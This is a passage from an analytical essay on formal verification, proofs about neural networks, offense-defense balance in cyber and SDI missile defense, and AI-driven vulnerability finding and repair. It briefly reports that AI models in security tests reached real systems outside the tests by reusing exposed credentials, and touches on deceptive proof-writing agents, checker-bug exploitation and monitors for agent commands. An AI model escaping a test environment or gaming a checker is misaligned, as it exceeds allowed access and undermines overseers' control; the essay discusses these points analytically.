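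Google DeepMind's proofs about the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other services, come closer to what users care about. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the ARM machine code compiled from the protocol's standard code. (DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".) The properties proved include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, but not the rest of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

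Two smaller projects from the same autumn address ordinary x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers everything a compiled Linux program does, including the standard library code inside it. Proving the compiled program directly removes the need to trust the compiler. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI models, has proofs for six processor families that each routine computes the right function and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The second property blocks some timing attacks of a kind that seL4's proofs did not cover, as long as the model of the processor's timing is accurate.

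Program size is therefore a much weaker objection to proving properties like these than it was. Nobody has yet verified a program of 10 million lines as a whole, but the labor of writing the proofs is much less of an obstacle. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers describe a manual proof about a blockchain's fees that took them four person-weeks in July 2025. They would not be surprised if AI agents did more than 95 percent of that work today.

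### Why anyone should believe a million-line proof

Parnas's doubt about long proofs had a well-known precedent. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) returns to that debate and attributes the new interest in verification to AI coding. People understand less of the code that AI writes for them, so they need another reason to trust it.

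Proof checkers have largely answered the objection because people no longer need to read the proof. Human readers needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians can rely on it without reading those lines, provided they trust the checker and have read the definitions and the final statement. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, draws the same conclusion for software. An AI may produce nonsense while searching for a proof, but the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

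Proof checkers can have bugs too, so Kleppmann overstates a little when he says it is "virtually impossible" to sneak a false proof past one. Sozeau and colleagues, who worked on verifying the Rocq checker, reported in 2020 that its users had found about one critical bug a year. Mathematicians rarely hit such a bug by accident, but an AI that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one is more likely to. Keles notes that people now discuss this possibility whenever a new Lean proof appears. Nothing suggests that any of the 2026 proofs depends on such a bug. People can reduce the risk by running the same proof through independently written checkers. These are easier to write than independent versions of a whole defense system because a checker is small and has an exact specification.

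### Many computers, some of them damaged

Programs that run on several computers at once are harder to verify, because messages can arrive in a vast number of orders. Researchers began to publish machine-checked proofs of realistic distributed programs around 2015. *Verdi*, by Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, presented a framework for such proofs. Their group later used it to verify an implementation of Raft, a protocol that lets servers keep identical copies of data.

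Verdi also addresses damaged equipment. Its users choose a fault model, a precise list of what can go wrong. For example, the network may lose, duplicate or reorder messages, and servers may crash and restart. The users then prove that the program behaves correctly despite those faults. This is progress, because Parnas had considered such proofs beyond the methods of his day.

But the proof covers only the faults on the list. Raft needs a majority of its servers, so a group of five keeps working after two crashes and stops after three. It also assumes that a server either works properly or goes silent. If an enemy can take over servers and make them send false messages, the designers need a different protocol, with at least seven servers to tolerate two compromised ones. SDI's designers could use a theorem of this kind to work out how much damage the network can take, but a Soviet attack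 could still exceed that limit.

AI has so far helped more with verifying large programs than with verifying concurrent ones. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries cover only single-threaded programs, and seL4's main proofs assume one processor core.

### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, including the Verdi version of Raft. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

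| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and users | 11 | A duplicated packet made a server overwrite newer data with older data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not rule out carrying out one request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None found |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. That is impressive, because even mature unverified systems have many such errors. However, the three systems were research prototypes, and three is too few to show how common each kind of bug is.

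Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the programs ran in. One program expected a whole request to arrive in a single piece and crashed when it arrived in two. Three more bugs appeared when a server tried to recover from a crash or a disk error, which the fault-tolerance proofs were meant to cover. Another bug let a user hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made the servers return wrong values for other items. An attacker would look for errors like this. The connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long, so the researchers could build a toolkit that tests it heavily. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

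*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026 that gave a similar result with AI-written code. Ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a file compression program. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold for a program that never made files smaller, so the proofs cover the compression format as well. In the experiment, a Claude agent attacked the code after the proofs and documentation had been removed.

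After about 106 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find one in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that every proof about such a program assumes is correct. A 156-byte file with an enormous stated data size could trigger the error. A similar file could crash lean-zip by making it request more memory than the computer had, because nobody had verified the code that reads the file's header.

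People do not always know what a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified all the core components of its zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that produces short certificates showing that a program ran correctly. Gunton later described limits of that work that its developers knew about and gaps they had missed.

### The missing specification

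Parnas regarded "automatic programming" as another name for programming in a higher-level language than people had used before. Somebody still has to describe the task, and a mistake in the description becomes a mistake in the program. This is partly out of date, because today's AI models can turn a few sentences of English into working code and choose the method themselves, which no system of 1985 could do. But when the description leaves out a case, such as the missile headed for East Germany, the model has to guess what the program should do.

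In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modeling. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude restate some of the company's code in a formal language and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows the corrected code is right. Their company sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the reasoning is sound, because an AI that misunderstands a program's purpose can write the same misunderstanding into the specification.

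Keles wants people to name the property they have verified instead of saying "formally verified software." When a proof took years, other researchers read the specification closely and built on the result, which gave them a chance to notice if the theorem was trivial. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software roughly a thousandfold, and no community of reviewers has grown at that rate. DeepMind's proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the model of the processor. That is a small fraction of the 6.5 million lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

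Engineers can test a specification even though they cannot prove that it expresses what they want. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that DeepMind's researchers tried their system on old versions of Signal with known flaws. The system identified the flaws, and the proofs could not be completed. The specification therefore excludes at least those mistakes, but it may still permit a flaw that nobody has discovered.

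Programs with good specifications tend to do jobs that people have defined themselves. The source language determines what a compiler's output should do, and decompressing a file must return its original contents. Keles contrasts a car's engine with its seat, because no formula defines a comfortable seat. SDI's designers could not fully define their software's job themselves, because it depended on what the enemy would do.

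### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and a short one for what it does. It multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and each unit applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. People can in principle prove things about it, but the number of cases makes this difficult. Each unit of that kind either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, or about 10⁹⁰.

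Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks of that size in *Reluplex* (2017) by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary. Their 45 networks were prototypes for advising pilots on how to avoid collisions. Each took a few measurements, such as the distance, speed and direction of the other aircraft, and chose one of five recommendations. The researchers proved, for instance, that certain networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They could specify this property because the inputs were a handful of physical quantities, and engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on those numbers.

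Nobody can write similar limits on pixel values to define which images contain a warhead. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a particular example. Later verifiers can prove this for some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and an annual competition has included one with about 138 million. For larger networks, verifiers can generally cover only smaller changes to the image or give weaker guarantees.

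*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a statistical method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. On a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method gave the right answer for 49 percent of the images and guaranteed, with a small stated risk of error, that no change up to a distance of 0.5 would alter it. A distance of 0.5 is enough to change one color value in one pixel by half its full range, or every value in the picture by about a third of one brightness step.

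A proof of local robustness stops an attacker from fooling the network with changes too small for people to notice. But a new decoy usually looks quite different from every recorded example, and then the proof guarantees nothing about it. A much larger network and a much faster verifier would not change this. The proofs also depend on assumptions that can be wrong in practice. In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors could let an attacker fool a network within the range a verifier had declared safe, because the verification assumed exact arithmetic and the computer running the network rounded its numbers.

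### "Guaranteed safe" AI

Despite these limits, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing AI safety on proofs, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may state a probability, and the world model may allow for uncertainty. The verifier can also check an AI's output, such as a plan or a program, instead of the neural network itself.

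In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson replied that a proof is always about a model, and that nobody has models of biology or human society detailed enough to support strong guarantees about the real world. Even a perfect set of rules would need accurate data on the starting conditions, which people often cannot measure. He also expected little help from future AI, because being better at proofs would not provide the missing measurements.

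For software, the 2026 results favor Dalrymple and his colleagues. DeepMind's system has the structure they described. It can use unreliable or even deceptive AI agents to write the proofs, because the checker accepts only proofs of specifications that people have approved. Its world model describes an ARM processor, a machine that people designed and documented.

Dickson's objection is much stronger when the world model has to include an enemy or a living cell. Allowing for uncertainty helps only if the range of possibilities in the model includes what actually happens. A missile-defense model could include every decoy that physics permits, but the conclusion might then be that no program can distinguish all of them from warheads with the available sensors. Proving this would be valuable, but it would not provide a defense.

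### Specifying an attack

To prove that a program detects every attack, someone would have to specify what counts as an attack. For many attacks, the program's input is not enough to distinguish the attack from legitimate use. A login with a stolen password can be byte-for-byte identical to a login by the owner, so the specification would have to refer to the person's identity or intention, which the input does not contain.

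Screening DNA orders raises a similar problem. A specification could require a program to flag every order in which 50 letters in a row match an entry on a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that the program does so. But a sequence is dangerous because of what it does in a body, and no formula computes that from the letters. A customer might order a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or one that does the same harm with different letters, and the program could miss it even though the proof is valid.

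Defenders can avoid the problem when they can specify the outcome they want to prevent. The theorem about forward secrecy shows that no attacker with the powers the model allows can read old messages with newly stolen keys, so it does not need to describe what an attack looks like. The seL4 proofs likewise show that the kernel stops one program from writing to another's memory, whether or not the first program's author is malicious. This works because the computer controls access to the messages and the memory. A missile shield has no such control over incoming warheads, so it has to recognize them first.

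Engineers can prove parts of a system even when it is built around an unproved detector. For example, they could prove that every command from an AI agent passes through a monitor before a computer carries it out, and that nobody can switch off the monitor without a certain key. They would need other methods to establish how often the monitor recognizes a harmful command.

### Adding tests to a proof

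Proof and testing support each other, and reliability engineers can combine them in a simple formula:

P(failure) = P(failure | faulty) × P(faulty)

Here P(faulty) is the probability that the system contains any fault that could make it fail in the use in question, and P(failure | faulty) is the probability that a system with such a fault fails on a given demand. A system with no such fault never fails, so the fault-free case adds nothing to the total probability of failure.

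Suppose assessors study a proof and its assumptions and conclude that the system is 95 percent likely to be free of faults. The system also passes about 3,000 representative tests, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if it does have faults. Ignoring the chance that a less reliable system passed by luck, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. The assessors would need about 60,000 tests without a failure to support that figure by testing alone.

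The proof also improves on the even odds that a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another t. If assessors were 95 percent sure at the start that the system had no faults, the chance is at least 98.7 percent, however often a faulty version would fail. This improvement depends entirely on the 95 percent, which experts can judge but not measure.

An attacker who can trigger a known fault at will raises P(failure | faulty) from 0.001 to 1. The probability of failure then rises to 0.05, or 1 in 20, and the 3,000 tests no longer reduce it. Only lowering P(faulty) helps against such an attacker, so proof is more useful to a defender under attack than to an airline.

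The 5 percent value of P(faulty) might consist of a 4 percent chance that the specification omits something important, a 1 percent chance that an assumption about the hardware or the surroundings is false, and a 0.01 percent chance that the checker accepted a bad proof. A checker ten times as reliable would then make almost no difference, while halving the risk in the specification would cut the total to about 3 percent. If a detector is supposed to recognize every attack, its specification almost certainly omits something, so P(faulty) is close to 1 whatever anyone proves about the code. The result then depends on how likely the attacker is to find an input that the detector gets wrong.

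## Attackers' advantages weighed against the gains from proof

An attacker's chance of finding such an input depends partly on advantages that have little to do with the quality of the defender's code. The common claim that offense beats defense combines several of these. Attackers choose the time and place, may need only one success, can often defeat a defense for less than it cost to build, and can study it before they attack. The size of each advantage can vary from one contest to another, and a proof removes some of them completely but does not affect others.

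### Four advantages in a missile war

The Eastport Study Group calculated how much a missile defense loses when the attacker chooses the launch site. At any moment, most satellites in low orbits are far from that site. A satellite with a range of 2,000 kilometers covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If the satellites are evenly spread and all the missiles are launched from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the satellites can reach them during the boost phase, so the defender needs about 40 satellites in orbit for each one that can fight. Launches from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers would bring about 10 percent of the satellites into range, and in midcourse the share rises to between 30 and 40 percent. But crowding missiles together makes them easier for the other side to destroy on the ground.

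The attacker's choice of when to strike could matter even before the shield was finished. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the Soviets might attack the satellites while the United States was still putting them in orbit, and so prevent the shield from ever operating.

How much an attacker gains from needing only one success depends on what the defense is for. Suppose a shield has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each of 10,000 warheads. On average ten get through, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000. That is a disaster if the shield is meant to protect every city. But an attacker who wants to destroy the other side's missile silos needs thousands of successes and would get about ten.

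Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, proposed three conditions for any shield, and SDIO accepted them. The shield had to work, survive attacks on itself, and be "cost-effective" at the margin, meaning that the United States could maintain it "more easily than countermeasures could be taken" to defeat it. The last condition is known as the Nitze criterion.

The 2.5 percent figure makes the criterion hard to meet. SDIO's first satellites would have carried about ten interceptors each. If the Soviets added one missile at a single site, and one interceptor were enough to destroy it, the United States would have to put four more satellites in orbit, carrying 40 interceptors, to have one more interceptor within range. The shield would meet the criterion only if four satellites, including their launches, cost less than one missile. If the launch sites were spread out enough to bring 10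 percent of the interceptors into range, one satellite would be enough. This rough calculation assumes that the Soviets launch everything at once, since otherwise satellites with unused interceptors would move into range.

Some countermeasures would have had serious drawbacks for the Soviets. The Eastport panel noted that decoys and fast-burn rockets reduce the useful payload a missile can carry. But the Soviets could also attack the satellites, and OTA thought they could probably adapt existing ballistic missiles for this by the mid-1990s. SDIO replied that it could protect the satellites adequately. OTA also pointed out that most weapons designed for missile defense would be good enough to destroy satellites before they were good enough to destroy missiles.

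Soviet planners would have had years to study the shield. The Defense Department tried to make this harder by withholding OTA's chapters on countermeasures, but OTA objected that adversaries already knew their contents and that secrecy only stifled debate at home. Still, the Soviets could not have rehearsed an attack on the real shield, whereas an attacker can buy a copy of a commercial program and practice on it in private.

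### What software defenders can do first

Defenders of software have some advantages that SDI's operators would have lacked. They own the code and can examine the whole system, while an attacker usually gets a finished program and a limited number of ways in. They can also search for flaws before anyone outside has a copy. When they repair a flaw, the fix protects every user who installs it from every attack that relied on that flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 Mozilla used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

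One flaw is not always enough for an attack to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers often have to take several actions to complete an attack, and that defenders may detect any of them. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each, the defender has a 67 percent chance of noticing the attack, though this helps only if somebody responds before it is over.

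Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, accepts that complexity favors attackers in principle. If both sides hunt for randomly scattered flaws in an enormous program, the defender is unlikely to find all of them first. But she blames most actual failures of cyberdefense on poor management, and attributes most successful attacks to the attackers' simpler goals. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The attackers' greatest expense was intelligence. They had to learn how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and stealing files was not enough because computers generally do not hold such knowledge. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian program by less than three months.

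One case cannot settle the matter, and by her own account both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent. She has better support for her more general conclusion that asking who has the advantage makes sense for a particular operation between particular opponents, but not for cyberspace as a whole.

Skilled labor accounted for most of the costs on both sides of Stuxnet, and AI can now do part of that labor. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies Slayton's argument to this change. It suggests that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker organizations and states fall further behind, a difference that an average over all defenders would hide.

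### When both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains from a given outlay. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed that this ratio can change, and even reverse, when both sides increase their spending in step, although people often quote it as a fixed number, such as three to one.

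In their model of cyberattacks, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and repairs them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which security researchers call zero days. Their expected number is

A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker is left with 90 zero days on average. If better tools help each side find 500, the attacker has 250. But if each side finds 900, the number falls back to 90, and at 990 it is about 10. Equal progress helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

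Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

The defender gains in the end only if it can cover every point of attack, and the two researchers doubt that this is possible in missile defense. Suppose the defender fires D interceptors at A missiles, sharing them out evenly, and each interceptor has a probability P of hitting. The expected number of missiles that get through is

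A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, 4 percent of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000, so when both sides double their forces, the number of missiles that get through doubles too. To escape this, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe were considering an attack on a single warship. Orbiting interceptors would have more room, but SDI would also have faced the 2.5 percent problem and the decoys.

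The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but in software, two teams using similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 500 of 1,000 flaws and the defender repairs its 500 in time. The attacker has 250 left if the discoveries are unrelated, but none if both sides found the same 500. Similarity between AI models may therefore help defenders here, although it weakens a defense made of several detectors.

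### A thousand flaws

Counting zero days understates the problem for a defender who cannot afford a single breach. Suppose a program has n flaws, and an attacker has an independent probability q of managing to use any one of them. The attacker fails on all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a system has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding with each one (q = 0.005), the attacker is almost certain to get in.

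| Share of flaws removed | Flaws left | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 92% |
| 70% | 300 | 78% |
| 90% | 100 | 39% |
| 99% | 10 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5% |

Removing the first 500 flaws lowers the chance of a breach by less than 8 percentage points, while removing 90 of the last 100 lowers it by about 34. Partial proof can therefore disappoint. If memory errors make up 70 percent of a program's flaws, proving that the program has none takes enormous effort and still leaves a 78 percent chance of a breach. The same effort is much more worthwhile if it takes the program from 100 flaws to 10.

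The result depends almost entirely on n × q, the average number of flaws the attacker can use. Attackers who become ten times as good at using each flaw therefore roughly cancel the work of a defender who has removed 90 percent of them. With q at 0.05, the chance of a breach is 99 percent for 100 flaws and 40 percent for 10. A valid proof leaves no flaws of the kind it covers, so for that kind neither q nor the attacker's study of the code matters. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, extra spending by the attacker gains nothing against the proved property, so the defense easily meets the Nitze criterion there. The defender's remaining work is to renew the proof whenever the program changes.

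Proof also gives information that a search for flaws cannot. A team that has repaired 900 flaws does not know whether 100 or 10,000 remain, so it does not know which row of the table applies to it.

The table probably understates the benefit of ordinary repair, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If defenders use the same tools as attackers, they tend to remove the flaws that attackers would have found first. If the 100 that remain are harder to exploit, with q at 0.001, the chance of a breach is about 10 percent instead of 39 percent.

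### Flaws that keep arriving

Programmers also add new flaws with new code. The number of flaws at any time is the rate at which they are added multiplied by their average lifetime. A program that gains 10 flaws a month that each last 100 months will have about 1,000. If AI helps defenders cut the average lifetime to 10 months, about 100 will be left. Defenders would have to find and repair the average flaw within a month to get down to 10 flaws, which would mean a 5 percent chance of a breach.

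Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this inflow and concludes that repair can become the bottleneck. In the example above, defenders who start searching ten times as fast will find about 100 flaws in the first month instead of 10. If the maintainers can repair only 20 a month, a backlog builds up, and they may also get worse at picking out the dangerous flaws. Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems, built around hubs, in which AI had made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity brought the final risk score to 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent brought it only to 0.83, and doing both brought it to 0.62. Weakening connections therefore helped less than faster repair in this simulation, although according to the abstract it sometimes helps more in networks of this kind. The simulation's settings were invented,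 so the order could be different in a real network.

Two more models from 2026 help explain when defenders can catch up. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that repeated discovery and repair will eventually protect an AI system against every attack on a finite list, provided that each remaining attack keeps some chance of being discovered, the repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the list keeps growing, defenders may eventually stop each attack but never be able to stop all of them at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds growth in the attackers' activity. In its main model, the expected total number of successful exploits stays finite only if this activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so a defender who speeds up only one of them can still fall behind.

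If a developer accepts new code only with a proof, the kinds of flaws the proof covers never reach users, so nobody has to wait for users to install a repair. For those flaws, the program is like one that never changes, which is the easy case in both Faghani's model and Garfinkel and Dafoe's.

### Who gains more from AI

Landolt and colleagues note that an attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit, and strike, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. That wait is a large part of the defender's trouble. The patch itself helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, and the time they need to turn that comparison into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

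Landolt and colleagues modeled attacker and defender as players in a game and added the AI laboratory that supplies both. Releasing a better model to everyone at once did not help the defender and could make things worse, because the attacker still had fewer steps to complete. Releasing it to defenders first did help. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of what each side could do from a panel of language models, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Their result is still a good argument for giving defenders a head start. But because they modeled only a single release and a small number of flaws, it doesn't contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, in whose analysis defenders gain only after finding most of the flaws in their systems.

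Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports two of his reasons. Automated tools do well when they get a clear signal of success or failure, which attacks provide and defensive work often doesn't. Defenders also risk more, since a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down their own business, while a failed attack may do the attacker no harm.

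Both reasons are strong for actions on live systems but much weaker for proofs. A proof checker gives the defender's AI the clear signal that Chismon says defense usually lacks, and a failed proof attempt doesn't harm anyone's network. This may be why AI has progressed so rapidly in verification while automated defense of running systems remains unreliable.

Some contrary evidence comes from contests in which AI agents attack one another's computers while keeping their own services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended successfully, when a defense counted as successful only if the service stayed available. A small study can miss a real difference, so this result does not show that the two sides are equal. The contests also left out the slow part of defense, getting millions of users to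 install a patch.

Researchers have not settled whether AI favors offense or defense overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward offense but do not agree, and the International AI Safety Report's 2025 update called AI's effect unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds offense favored in biology, where the human body cannot be patched like software.

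### Routes around the proof

An attacker who cannot break the code can try something else. Suppose that, besides the flaws, he has a 30 percent chance of getting in with a stolen password. The chance of a breach is now

1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is again 0.005, removing 99 percent of the flaws lowers the chance of a break-in to 33 percent rather than 5 percent, and removing every flaw lowers it only to 30 percent. Attackers will probably also shift the effort they used to spend on flaws to other methods. If this gives them a second, independent 30 percent chance with passwords, they will get into a program with perfect code 51 percent of the time.

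Recent attacks suggest that these routes matter a great deal. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI tools can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. During security tests the previous summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A proof that a program never crashes would not have stopped someone who logged in with a valid key.

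Attackers can also get around a proof by exploiting mistakes in the specification or hardware flaws such as Spectre. They can look for specification mistakes with the same AI tools that defenders use to write the proofs.

Some of the other routes are expensive for attackers. The spies who gathered information for Stuxnet cost more and took more risks than people searching code from a desk. If proof forces attackers to recruit an employee or tamper with a chip, many attacks become too expensive, though still possible. Stolen passwords are a much cheaper substitute, so they determine how much a defender gains from proof. The NCSC says established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If such measures cut the 30 percent chance to 1 percent, then removing 99 percent of the flaws would leave about a 6 percent chance of a breach. With the same measures but without the proofs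 and repairs, the chance of a breach would be 99 percent.

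## AI in cyberdefense

AI now does much of the work of repairing and guarding software. Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch, test it and get users to install it. If an attacker still gets in, they have to notice and respond. AI is strongest at the first steps, where a computer can check its answers within minutes. There is much less evidence that AI can respond well to an attack in progress, which is the step most like SDI's battle management.

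### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated repair is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The semifinal cut 42 teams to seven, and in the final, in August 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the final from the contest database and the teams' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, but they also discuss that team's failures openly.

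The organizers planted 63 flaws in programs of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that the answers would not be in any language model's training data. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A system earned one or two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program misbehave, and three to six for a patch. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a high share of wrong answers reduced a team's total.

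In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put the number at 25.

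DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this counts any single success as a task, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure slightly overstates the cost of a patch, because several teams often patched the same flaw. Neither figure includes two years of development. Even so, $8,300 is not much for finding and repairing a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars just for reporting one.

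Team Atlanta won with 393 points, nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crippled the systems that finished second and third. Another team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before its main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three.

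The contest results fit Parnas's argument about SDI software. The contestants were large new programs that had gone through three practice rounds, but they still broke down when the real workload differed from what their builders expected. Nobody could repair them until the contest was over.

### Finding flaws and confirming them

AI models have become much better at finding software flaws since that final. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

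Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that by 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the public catalog of software flaws, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

Even if the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of new entries doubles, in this case from roughly 670 to 1,400. Other counts differ. Cisco's researchers found that newly published flaws rose by 105 percent from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are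 rocketing*). All three sources imply that attackers are using more flaws than a year ago, but they differ on whether exploitation is growing as fast as discovery.

A flaw that crashes a program is easy to confirm by running the input that triggers it. Other flaws need a person's judgment, which now limits how quickly they can be confirmed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partner organizations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. By November its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94 percent) valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

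Volunteer maintainers can be harder to convince. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. The reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the 94 percent figure does not apply to them. Curl's code is also unusually well examined. But the example shows that when it is easy to search for vulnerabilities, the work of confirming them can fall to people who didn't ask for it.

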